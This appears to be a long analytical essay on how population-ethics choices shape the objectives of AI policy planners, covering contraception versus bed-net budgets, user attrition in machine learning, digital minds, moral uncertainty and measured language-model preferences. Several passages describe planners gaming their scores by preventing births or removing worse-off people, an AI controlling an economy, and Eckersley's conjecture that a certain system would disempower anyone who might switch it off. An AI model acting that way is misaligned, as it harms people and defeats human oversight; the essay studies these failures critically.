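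Contraception breaks even when *c* is 58.5. If we instead apply a weight to the healthy years in new lives, it breaks even at 300/12,000, or 2.5%. If half the averted births were only postponed, and the later children had equally good lives, the break-even weight would be 5%.

If each program keeps the same return as it grows, the planner spends its whole budget on the program with the highest return. Raising *c* from 60 to 62 would then move every dollar from bed nets to contraception.

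### Beyond the menu

A more capable planner would also look for options that nobody listed. Suppose it minimizes child deaths in a district where 10,000 children are born each year and 600 of them die early. If malaria causes 100 of those deaths, bed nets can avert at most 100. Preventing all 10,000 births would avert all 600, and no policy can beat zero deaths.

Switching to the death rate changes which births the planner would prevent. Suppose 1,000 of the births carry a 20% risk of early death, so they account for 200 of the 600 deaths. If the planner prevents those births, the rate falls from 60 to 44 deaths per 1,000 births, although no child is any safer.

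Minimizing shortfall also leads toward a world without births, and it counts against the bed nets too once enough later generations are included. If each saved child later adds one more child to the population, each new generation adds 250 years of shortfall. Two generations cancel the original gain of 500 years, and a third makes saving the children a net loss. This is a small-scale version of Campbell's point that minimizing shortfall can favor human extinction.

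A planner that maximizes everyone's healthy years would start by cancelling the contraception program, because doing so adds 11,700 healthy years and saves money. How many people it would add depends on the resources they need. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that has taken control of a fully automated economy, where extra people share the output without adding to it. It concludes that an AI maximizing total wellbeing would create the largest possible population, with lives barely worth living. An AI maximizing average wellbeing would prefer few people, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing."

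The conclusion about the total is too strong for a simple version of that economy. Suppose output is fixed, everyone gets an equal share, and utility rises with the logarithm of consumption from zero at a neutral level *z*. If the planner's score is population to the power β times utility per person, the best level of consumption is

*z* × *e*^(1/β)

where *e* is about 2.718. The table takes the neutral level of $290 a year implied by Adhami and colleagues' main estimate. The last column compares the result with a population that shares the same output at $38,000 each.

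| β | Best consumption per person | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total) | $790 | 48 times as large |
| 0.5 | $2,140 | 18 times as large |
| 0.2 | $43,000 | 0.9 times as large |
| 0 (average) | as high as possible | one person |

On the total view, people would live on about 2.7 times the neutral level, with about a fifth of an average American's yearly utility. That would be a severe loss for anyone who has $38,000 now, but it is not a life barely worth living. Adding still more people would lower total utility, because each new person takes consumption from everyone else. The repugnant conclusion is about which population would be better, not which one a planner with fixed resources could create. The dollar figure is very uncertain. Halving the value of a statistical life raises the neutral level to $3,400 and the best consumption level to about $9,200.

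A planner that maximizes the yearly average can take a different shortcut by removing people whose wellbeing is below average. Suppose 90 people have a wellbeing of 80 this year and ten have 30, so the average is 75. Doubling the wellbeing of those ten would raise the average to 78, but driving them out of the country would raise it to 80. Their deaths would have the same effect on later years' averages.

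An average over everyone who ever lives removes the reward for ending lives early, because a shortened life still counts and usually lowers the average. It still favors preventing the births of people whose lives would be below average. In the three-program example, the average acts roughly like a critical level set at the current average. Contraception scores 1,300 on the formula above, well above bed nets, if people average 65 healthy years, but −700 if they average 55. A planner could therefore reject the contraception program using a poor district's average and approve it using the national one.

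None of these counts includes whether a woman wants the pregnancy she has or avoids. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains why such omissions are dangerous. In its model, which is based on earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an AI values only one of two goods. It provides as little of the other as it can, because that good uses up resources and adds nothing to the score. Asking for consent likewise takes time and money and adds nothing to these counts. A planner that minimizes child deaths or shortfall would improve its score by preventing births against the parents' wishes, and one that maximizes everyone's healthy years would improve its score by forcing births. Governments have already coerced people into having children, and into not having them, to meet targets.

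The impossibility theorems imply that no formula can remove every bad incentive. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies one of them, by Arrhenius, to the objectives of AI systems. A human analyst may never face a choice where a formula's worst implication matters, but a planner that searches widely is more likely to find one, especially if the formula gives the bad option a high score.

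### Why a fixed list of people stops working

Counting only people who will exist whatever the planner does avoids rewarding it for adding or preventing births. To count this way, the planner needs a way to identify those people, and the simplest is to list everyone alive when it makes the plan.

Suppose everyone lives to 80 and the population is constant. Three-quarters of the people alive after 20 years are on the list, half are after 40 years, and none are after 80. Suppose also that building a sea wall would deprive present people of 1,000 healthy years, because the money would otherwise pay for clinics. From year 60, the wall would save 200 healthy years of life each year for a century, spread evenly across all ages.

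The wall saves 20,000 healthy years, but only 500 of them go to people on the list, so the planner rejects it. If another planner drew up a new list in year 60, the same wall would save people on that list 8,000 healthy years. The second planner would strongly favor the wall, but the first would not have built it. The first planner would also approve any policy that gave people on its list one extra healthy year, however much it harmed people living after year 80.

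Adding everyone who will be born whichever option the planner chooses doesn't extend the list far. Campbell quotes a passage in which Parfit suggests that after one or two centuries a community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy it chose. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

Counting only present people can also make a planner accept enormous risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to develop AI far more capable than humans if only existing people count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without such AI. His models, which allow for safety progress and discounting, suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

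A cruder calculation shows where the result comes from. If people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,000, the planner breaks even at a 4% chance of success, so it would accept a 96% chance of killing everyone. It counts only the years left to people now alive, which are just 0.4% of what a catastrophe would destroy if humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that this stance is correct, and that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

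### Systems that lose the users they serve badly

Maximizing an average risks driving out the worst-off, and a similar effect has been measured in machine learning. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error over the available data. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) points out that this applies average utilitarianism to users. But users can leave, and those who do stop supplying data for the next round of training.

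Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues analyzed this feedback in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). In their simplest example, a system must give everyone the same answer, but one group needs the answer 1 and the other needs −1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the system's answer and the one she needs, and the share of users who stay is *e*^(−loss). The table applies their formulas to different group sizes.

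| Minority share | Best single answer | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Majority who stay | Minority who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% | 37% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 53% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 96% | 4% |

When the groups are equal in size, the system treats everyone alike. But Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this balance is unstable, so a chance difference in size grows. As the minority shrinks, its members get much worse answers while the average loss falls by almost two-thirds. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes the same effect: overall accuracy can improve because the badly served group counts for less in the average.

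Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier with two groups, each gaining 1,000 new users per round. The classifier began with similarly high accuracy for both, but in most runs its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A version trained on the worst plausible mix of users, a method that gives more weight to people with large errors, kept its accuracy at about 80%.

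Hashimoto and colleagues then tested text-prediction systems with 1,000 online workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American or standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. With average-error training, the estimated retention rate for the African-American English group was 0.7. Worst-case training raised it to 0.85 and only slightly reduced retention in the other group. Each worker tried the system once, and the researchers simulated the long-run effects from the workers' answers. The experiment therefore shows that people notice the difference in quality, but not that a real service lost users over time.

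In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) later analyzed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, counting a user as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. People with niche tastes may leave for reasons other than poor recommendations, so the gap doesn't prove that the algorithm drove them away. But when Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their model to the platform's data, it predicted that niche users would drop out.

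Their theory also shows that a system can lose even a large minority. The system favors one group once that group's share of users passes a threshold, which depends on how similar the groups look to the algorithm and how often each returns. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the threshold started at 53%, so use by both groups grew at first and the early results showed no problem. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the system lost one of the groups.

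Zhang, Tekin and Khalili (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, found that some groups can vanish from the user pool even when the system satisfies a common fairness rule. A company may not notice this from its own figures, because, as *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) describes, a platform can do well for the users it has and badly for everyone else.

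Maximizing a total can have the same effect if the planner looks only at the short run. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) reports that maximizing the number of matches on a dating platform concentrates them on popular users and prompts unpopular ones to leave. In tests that included data from a major dating platform, an algorithm designed to retain users kept significantly more users. Retention is a poor measure of wellbeing, though, because a government could increase it by forbidding people to leave.

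The parallel with births is limited. A person who gives up on a music service still exists and may be happier with another one, while a person who is never born has no alternative and, on many views, loses nothing. These systems also minimize error on the current data, and the departures are an unplanned side effect. A planner that predicted departures and maximized its future average could raise that average by causing them.

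### Populations of digital minds

A planner that counts wellbeing may also have to decide whether software can have any. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The experts gave a median probability of 90% that such minds are possible in principle, and put the chance that someone will create them at 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue, without claiming proof, that some existing language agents, which combine a language model with memory and planning, may already have wellbeing even without consciousness.

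If digital minds do count, they could quickly dominate a total. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with the hardware could copy such minds in moments. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A planner that valued all years equally could then replace 60 years of human life with 7,200 years of digital life. *Suicidal Compassion*, a polemical guest essay published by AI Frontiers (2026), warns that maximizing total wellbeing could recommend replacing humanity for this reason. That follows if the total is the planner's only objective, but someone can value digital wellbeing and still hold that people have a right not to be replaced.

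Other ways of counting have different problems. Suppose a company creates a million copies of a mind for a day's work and then deletes them. A planner that measures how far each life falls short of an ideal 85 years would record a loss of nearly 85 million years, however pleasant the day was. Average happiness would rise if the copies were happier than humans, even though no human was better off.

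Counting only people who will exist whatever the planner does gives no credit for making new minds, but it doesn't fully protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind on faster hardware could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Once such a mind exists, speeding it up benefits someone the planner counts, so the planner could give it electricity that humans would otherwise use. The planner would also have to decide whether a copy of a mind is a new person or more of the same one.

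### Planners in use

Published examples work with short lists of options, and several leave the decision to people. This mostly supports the objection that no government would let so crude a planner choose its policies, but at least one example used a count from this section as its objective.

In *Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions* (2017), Bent, Remy and colleagues had AI agents search for the best malaria policy in a simulation of a district in western Kenya. The agents chose what share of the population to cover with bed nets and with indoor spraying over five years, and scored each policy by its cost per DALY averted. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (2021) based its reward on the same kind of cost-effectiveness analysis.

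Details of the score that an analyst might overlook affect what an optimizer does. Bent and colleagues used a life expectancy of 46.6 years, so the death of anyone older added no lost years. Their formula also discounted every year lost to a death as heavily as the last one, so a newborn's death counts for 11.3 years, a 14-year-old's for 12.1 and a 30-year-old's for 10.

Cost per DALY is itself an average, and using it led one of the agents to prefer a smaller benefit. The agent's top policy covered 55% of people with nets, used no spraying and averted 8,690 DALYs at $25.50 each. Adding spraying for 21% of people averted 11,600 DALYs at $26.80 each. The extra 2,910 DALYs cost about $31 each, which is still cheap, but they raised the average cost, so the agent ranked the larger policy lower. Chance differences between simulation runs could account for some of the gap between the two policies.

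The simulation had a fixed population, so births could not affect the score. But Bent and colleagues described their platform as easy to extend, and the problem would appear if a later team added births and contraception without changing the objective. If 20 of every 1,000 newborns would die of malaria in infancy, preventing 1,000 births would avert about 225 DALYs by the paper's formula, so the planner would count contraception as a way of controlling malaria.

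Planners for economic policy also work in simulated worlds. *The AI Economist* (2021) trained a planner to choose policies for learning agents that respond to its decisions. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model adjusts tax brackets for simulated workers. The workers respond only by choosing how much to work, so the planner cannot change who is born.

Newer systems for public health advise officials instead of replacing them. *EpiWorld* (2026) combines a language model with a learned simulation of an epidemic, and experts decide whether to approve its recommendations. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) gives each region its own AI assistant. *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (2025) tested how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would divide 1,000 lead-testing kits among a city's neighborhoods.

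Requiring a human official's approval protects against forced contraception or a ban on fertility treatment, but it helps less with options she never sees. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 health programs by how much shortfall each removes and shows her the ten best. She can reject all ten, but she may never learn that bed nets were on the original list.

Experts can also influence the search. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, 2026) worked with Ethiopia's health ministry on choosing which rural health posts to upgrade. An algorithm picks sites that cover the most people, and a language model revises the plan to follow written advice from experts. Two settings limit how much coverage the plan can give up to follow that advice. At their strictest, they guarantee at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With both at half strength, the guarantee falls to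 22%.

The upgraded posts offer care during and after childbirth, so better access could affect how many babies survive, but the coverage score treats the number of people in each place as fixed. An expert could use her written advice to ask for more weight on places where many newborns die, but she would still have to decide how much coverage to give up elsewhere.

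## Setting the value of a new life when people disagree

Suppose a planner has $1 million to spend on either contraception or bed nets. An additional year of contraception costs $20 and is worth 0.7 units on GiveWell's estimate, so the money would buy 50,000 years, worth 35,000 units. It would also avert about 2,450 unwanted births. If each averted birth counted as much as an infant's death, the loss would be about 206,000 units. The bed nets are worth 25,000 units and, for simplicity, have no effect on births.

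| Weight on new lives | Contraception | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 24,700 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 14,400 | 25,000 |
| 17% | 0 | 25,000 |
| 20% | −6,200 | 25,000 |
| 100% | −170,800 | 25,000 |

Funding contraception beats funding bed nets if the weight on a new life is below about 5%, and is worse than leaving the money unspent if the weight is above 17%. Serious people support weights at both ends of the table, so the planner's designers need a way to choose a weight that doesn't require them to agree.

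### Asking people for a number

To set the weight on a new life, the designers could survey the people with a stake in the decision and use their answer, much as GiveWell consulted its staff and donors before choosing a weight of zero. The weight is a value judgment, and the people who pay for a program or live with its results have a better claim to make it than a programmer does.

The result depends on how the designers combine the answers. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 choose a weight of 0%, 25 choose 10% and 15 choose 100%. The median is 0%, so the planner buys contraception. The mean is 17.5%, and at that weight contraception does slightly more harm than good.

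The value given to a new life also depends on who is asked, and people who may never be born can't take part. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley warns in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that an AI system that learns its values by pooling the preferences of existing people may already be biased toward counting only those people.

Simulated people would be cheaper to survey. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, proposes retraining language models to match the preferences of an imaginary citizens' assembly, whose members are based on US census profiles. dynomight, a blogger, asked models what share of Western adults would agree with various acts, such as painlessly killing a grandmother to donate her wealth. The predictions looked good, but dynomight cautioned that the questions were conventional puzzles. Models would have less to imitate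 on the value of a birth, because few citizens have a settled opinion about it.

### Acting only where the weights agree

The designers could instead let the planner act only when the ranking is the same at every weight in a range, which would turn the earlier check for agreement between formulas into a rule. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that many practical questions lack such agreement.

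In the budget example, the only comparison that holds at every weight from 0 to 100% is that bed nets are better than leaving the money unspent. The planner therefore buys bed nets, even though contraception is better at the lowest weights. The rule favors programs that don't affect births, because a program that does is unlikely to be the better option at every weight.

The rule also favors whatever the planner is already doing. If the planner were already funding contraception, the rule would stop it from switching to bed nets, because the switch looks like a loss at a weight of zero. Narrowing the range of weights would settle the choice, for contraception at 0–4% or for bed nets at 6–100%, but then the designers would be choosing the answer by choosing the range.

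### Averaging over rival theories

Greaves and Ord defend a procedure that always gives an answer. The planner assigns each theory a *credence*, the probability that the theory is correct, and picks the option with the highest *expected moral value*. An option's expected moral value is the average of its values under the theories, weighted by those credences.

A planner with 80% credence in neutrality and 20% in the total view gives new lives a weight of 20%, provided the value of saving a child is the same on both theories. Contraception then scores −6,200. The planner rejects the program despite being 80% sure that it does good, because the loss on the total view is about five times the gain on neutrality.

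The best argument for the procedure is that people handle ordinary risks this way. Greaves and Ord give the example of locking a bicycle outside an office. The chance of theft on any one day may be under 5%, but turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bicycle. A planner that instead followed whichever theory had the highest credence could choose an option that it is 90% sure is much worse than another, if there are many theories and the leading one has only 10%.

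The procedure needs a common scale, but the theories don't include one. In an example from Greaves and Ord, option A gives four people a wellbeing of 50 each, and option B gives sixteen people 25 each. A is better by 25 on the average view and B is better by 200 on the total view, so a planner with equal credence in each view would choose B. But multiplying every value on the average view by a million would not change how that view ranks the options, and the planner would then choose A.

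Greaves and Ord describe several ways to fix the scale. The planner can match two theories on a question where they agree, as in the budget example. It can stretch or shrink each theory's values until they have the same overall spread. Or it can treat the scale as part of each theory, so that the average view has many versions that differ only in the size of the stakes.

#### Why theories with larger stakes dominate

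Suppose a person with a wellbeing of 40 joins a population with an average wellbeing of 80. On the total view, this is a gain of 40 regardless of the population's size. The average falls by 3.6 points in a population of ten, by 0.04 points in a population of 1,000, and by five billionths of a point in a population of eight billion.

Suppose a planner has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and treats a point of average wellbeing as equal to a point of total wellbeing. The birth has a positive expected value once the existing population exceeds 98. If a point of average wellbeing counts for a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 99 million, still far below the world's population.

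Greaves and Ord show that, as the population grows, the total view also "overpowers" variable-value theories and theories that count only present people or people who exist either way, given any credence above zero. Defenders of variable-value theories wanted a rule that resembles the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. A planner that divides its credence between those two views ends up with a rule that resembles the average view in small populations and the total view in large ones.

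Greaves and Ord state that this result requires the exchange rate between theories to stay fixed as the population grows, and a critic can reject that condition. A planner might want both theories to agree on the value of making one existing person a point better off. In a population of *N*, that improvement raises the average by only 1/*N*, so the planner has to multiply all values on the average view by *N*. The birth then counts as a loss of nearly 40 on the average view in any large population, so the decision still depends on how much credence the planner gives each theory.

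Overpowering is harder to avoid when a choice affects whether future generations exist. In an example from Greaves and Ord, humanity will last another million years if it avoids imminent extinction, with seven billion new people per century. Present people can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. If the total view and a view that counts only existing people agree on the value of helping existing people, the gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the other. A planner should then choose the sacrifice even if its credence in the total view is only slightly more than 1% of its credence in the other view.

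Critical-level theories complicate this, because their stakes also grow with the number of people. A planner with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 50 should act as if it had 50% credence in a critical level of 10. If it gives enough credence to very high critical levels, it will oppose adding people.

Some readers will take these results as a reason to reject the procedure, because it leads the planner to a version of the repugnant conclusion even if the planner thinks that conclusion is almost certainly false. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with this reaction. They compare the case to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a wallet. However unlikely it is that he can deliver, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

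They think their own cases are more like buying insurance, because a sizeable minority of specialists accept the total view and so nobody should be almost certain it is false. This reply works for the contraception budget, where the stakes differ only by a factor of five, but it is weaker for their example of settling other planets, where they differ by a factor of 100 million.

### Large background populations

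Tarsney and Thomas (2022) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average and total views may agree in practice. A planner's credence in the average view may therefore not offset the total view.

Take the earlier example of ten people at 80 and a possible eleventh at 40. Suppose 10,000 other people, whom the choice does not affect, have an average wellbeing of 10. The birth now raises the overall average from 10.070 to 10.073, so it counts as an improvement under the average view. It also counts as an improvement under a critical-level formula with the level set at 10.

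Tarsney and Thomas prove that if the unaffected population is large enough, the average view and variable-value theories rank options the same way as a critical-level theory whose level is that population's average wellbeing.

The real background population includes the roughly 100 billion humans born so far. It may also include other mammals, and Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 660 quadrillion of them have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If the planner gives each animal less weight for having fewer neurons and a shorter life, the background is equivalent to about 23 trillion humans. Most of these animals were small and short-lived, so their average lifetime wellbeing was probably close to zero. The critical level would then also be near zero, so the average view would be almost the same as the total view.

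Who the average view includes in its average could change the contraception decision. Suppose the planner has 80% credence in neutrality, 10% in the total view and 10% in the average view, and all three agree on the value of saving a child. If the average covers only people alive today, a typical new life leaves it unchanged, so the combined weight on new lives is 10% and contraception is better than doing nothing. If the average includes all past mammals, a new life counts about as much on the average view as on the total view, so the weight rises to about 20% and contraception becomes worse than doing nothing.

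Defenders of the average view could respond by excluding everyone whom the planner cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two planners who share this rule can then work against each other:

1. The first planner can create one person at 0, who will die before the second planner acts, or one person at −1, who will live later.
2. The second planner will create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. It counts only those who live from then on.
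3. If the first planner chose the person at 0, the second picks the one at 6. The first planner's average is 3.
4. If the first planner chose the person at −1, the second picks the three at 5 to dilute her effect on the average. The first planner's average is then 3.5.

The first planner therefore creates the miserable person. But both planners would have scored higher if the first had chosen the person at 0 and the second had chosen the three people at 5.

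Tarsney and Thomas also found that Asheim and Zuber's rank-based formula does not converge in the usual way. With a large enough background population, adding one excellent life can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

### When neither option is better

The planner could also leave some options unranked. If the designers accept any weight from 0 to 20%, contraception scores between 35,000 and −6,200 while bed nets score 25,000 at every weight, so the planner ranks neither above the other. It can then reflect the disagreement and treat many births as neutral without Broome's contradiction. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that leave options unranked because it is unclear how to include them in an average.

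A planner with an incomplete ranking still needs a way to choose between unranked options. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, asking a person, and doing research to break the tie. Another is to treat unranked options as equally good, but this brings back the contradiction if the planner takes it literally.

A planner that may pick any option that isn't worse can also end up with a bad outcome. Suppose it is funding bed nets, worth 25,000 units. It may switch to contraception, because neither program is better than the other, and it does. By the time it considers switching back, it has spent a fifth of the money on closing one program and starting another, so the bed nets would be worth only 20,000 units. Neither this smaller program nor contraception is better than the other, so the planner may switch again. After two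 permitted switches, it would have lost 5,000 units and be funding a program that is worse than the original under every weight in the range.

The designers can prevent this by having the planner remember its earlier options and refuse any option clearly worse than one it could have kept. Two planners with the same values and options may then act differently because of their histories. The rule fails if separate agencies take the two steps and neither keeps track of what the other gave up.

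### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley thinks that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking at all. His argument starts from the impossibility theorems. The following example is a simplified version of one of them:

- World A has ten people at 80.
- World B has the same ten people at 81, plus 1,000 people at 1.
- World C has 1,010 people at 2.

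B seems no worse than A, because the original ten are better off and the others have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has higher total wellbeing and no inequality. But A seems better than C, where every life is barely worth living. No ranking can satisfy all three judgments.

Eckersley finds problems with several ways to resolve the conflict. The system could learn its values from people, but people make all three judgments. Its designers could set an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing, but if technology made a much larger population possible, the total would soon outweigh the average completely. They could also give up one of the judgments, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a system while ethicists and the public disagree about which one to give up.

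He concludes that the system should be uncertain and proves two results about how uncertain it has to be. If it leaves some pairs unranked, it must leave at least two of the three unranked, because if only one were unranked, the other two comparisons would together settle it.

If it instead assigns a probability to each judgment, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%, because at least one must be false. A system that assigns 90% to each of the first two can assign at most 20% to the third. If all three are equally likely to be false, each has at least a one-third chance of being false. In a cycle of *n* judgments, at least one must have a chance of 1/*n* or more of being false.

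Eckersley suggests that a system could act when one option is more likely to be best than any other by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule depends on how likely an option is to be better, but not on how much better it would be. A system with 80% credence in neutrality and 20% in the total view would judge contraception 80% likely to be better than leaving the money unspent. It would fund contraception under any margin below 60 percentage points, even though the expected value is negative. If the designers also account for the sizes of the gains and losses, they are back to expected moral value, which ranks every option and so must violate one of the judgments.

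Defenders of the total view object, more basically, that the theorems do not show that every complete ranking is equally doubtful. They reject the judgment that A is better than C and keep the other two. The theorems also apply only to people who accept all their conditions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that a ranking can avoid both conclusions while keeping the standard axioms of population economics.

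Eckersley's reply about public disagreement is a fair reason for political caution, but it does not follow from the theorems. It would apply even if a formula satisfied all its designers' intuitions.

He also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful AI systems safer. He suggests that a system certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one would tolerate other agents unless they probably threatened a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and one reason to doubt it is that a system that maximizes expected moral value is uncertain about ethics, yet people who might switch it off threaten its plans under nearly every theory it considers.

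### Protecting choice and referring decisions to people

The planner could also leave births out of its objective and treat reproductive choice as a constraint. It would first discard any option that pressures people to have children or not to have them, then rank the rest by their other effects. The history of sterilization targets and abortion bans is a strong argument for this approach. The approach is also compatible with most theories about the value of births because, as Greaves and Ord note, a planner can pursue good outcomes within moral limits.

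Suppose a charity offers contraception at $15 a year instead of $20 because it pays nurses for each woman who accepts, and some women feel unable to refuse. The estimated benefit of spending $1 million would then be about 47,000 units, more than for either of the other programs. The constraint rules this option out, but a planner that had only a weight on new lives, without the constraint, could accept it.

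The constraint doesn't decide between voluntary contraception and bed nets, since neither forces anyone to do anything. Leaving births out of the objective then has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, and the planner buys contraception. The designers also have to decide whether to leave out the extra resources for a woman's other children. If they do, contraception is worth 25,500 units, only 500 more than bed nets.

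The last procedure is to refer such decisions to people. The planner calculates the table at the start of this section and, because the best option depends on the weight, sends the choice to an official. She can ask what women in the district want, give reasons for her decision and answer to voters for it.

Almost every large policy affects births, so the planner needs a rule for which choices to refer. It could refer a choice only if counting missing or added lives at full weight would change the ranking of the options. The contraception budget meets this test, while a cancer treatment that barely affects births usually would not.

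Eckersley warns that people overlook important principles, can make a chain of decisions that ends badly, and often trust a decision tool too readily. Referral also passes the disagreement on without resolving it. One official may fund contraception and her successor may stop it, only because each has a different weight in mind. If the government gives them a common weight to prevent this, it has to choose that weight by one of the other methods.

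### What language models prefer

Designers who hand the budget to a language model without specifying a weight will get whatever values its training produced. To measure such values, the researchers behind *Utility Engineering* asked models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. For outcomes that involved *N* lives, they used the curve

utility = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

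where *a* and *b* depend on whose lives they are. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models' choices fit a utility function more closely.

The exchange rates are a poor guide to how a model would run a health budget. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to two adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a planner that used this curve would badly undervalue large programs. The question's wording also matters, since in an informal rerun of the published code, GPT-4o's preferences between nations became much weaker once the question spelled out what would be lost with each choice. The questions are also about saving lives, so they don't measure the weight a model gives to a birth.

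In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences are coherent. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed this test for 41% of the series without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing for 54% without reasoning and 74% with it.

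The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also dropped outcomes that could vary only in quantity, so their results provide little evidence about how models respond to larger numbers of lives.

Even stable preferences may not affect a model's other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models chose consistently about public policies and about saving lives across countries, religions and animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices.

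They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. When the model had ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its work 51% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the model to try hard raised the figure to 77%.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not work as incentives, which is reassuring if the worry is that a model might secretly pursue them while writing an essay. The finding is less reassuring for a planner, because the preferences do appear when a model chooses between outcomes, which is a planner's job.

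Tests of broader moral views come closer to population ethics. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models' answers strongly reject harming some people to help others and strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's good. This combination matches neither the general public's answers nor any moral theory. A model that answers this way might also reject forced contraception, but impartial concern for everyone doesn't settle whether "everyone" includes possible people.

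*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 usually favors present people over future generations. Given a choice between two fictional charities, it chose the future-focused one 16% of the time. The researchers then trained it on 6,000 stories in which characters argued for one side or the other. The figure rose to 69% even when the stories linked neither side with prestigious universities, and to 45% when characters from elite universities argued for helping present people. A preference that changes this much after light training is a weak basis for a budget. The charity questions also concern protecting future generations, which someone can support while being neutral about how many people those generations contain.

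Instructions can shift a model's values without retraining. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which telling models to reason from rules or from consequences changed their ethical choices, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed the most. *The AIs seem like EAs*, an informal test of ten model configurations in May 2026, found that their donation advice closely resembled that of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's estimates are influential in that movement, so a model that follows the movement's advice could adopt GiveWell's zero weight without anyone deciding that it should.

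Some researchers want to design an AI's values from scratch. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes that an AI should weight each person's or AI's wellbeing by how much they carry of the information that makes up its own identity, such as its memories and relationships. Individuals who carry the same information split the weight for it. Suppose ten people, each with a wellbeing of 80, share all of this information equally. The AI's score is 80. If an eleventh person with a wellbeing of 40 comes to share it too, the score falls to 76.4, as it would on the average view. Hendrycks intends the formula to give AI systems a stake in human flourishing, but it would also commit them to a controversial view about births.

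Designers could test what weight a model gives to new lives by giving it the contraception budget with different values for the bed nets. If it chooses contraception when the bed nets are worth 25,000 units but not when they are worth 30,000, its choices imply a weight between about 2.4% and 4.9%. Repeating the test with different wording and programs would show whether the model applies a stable weight.
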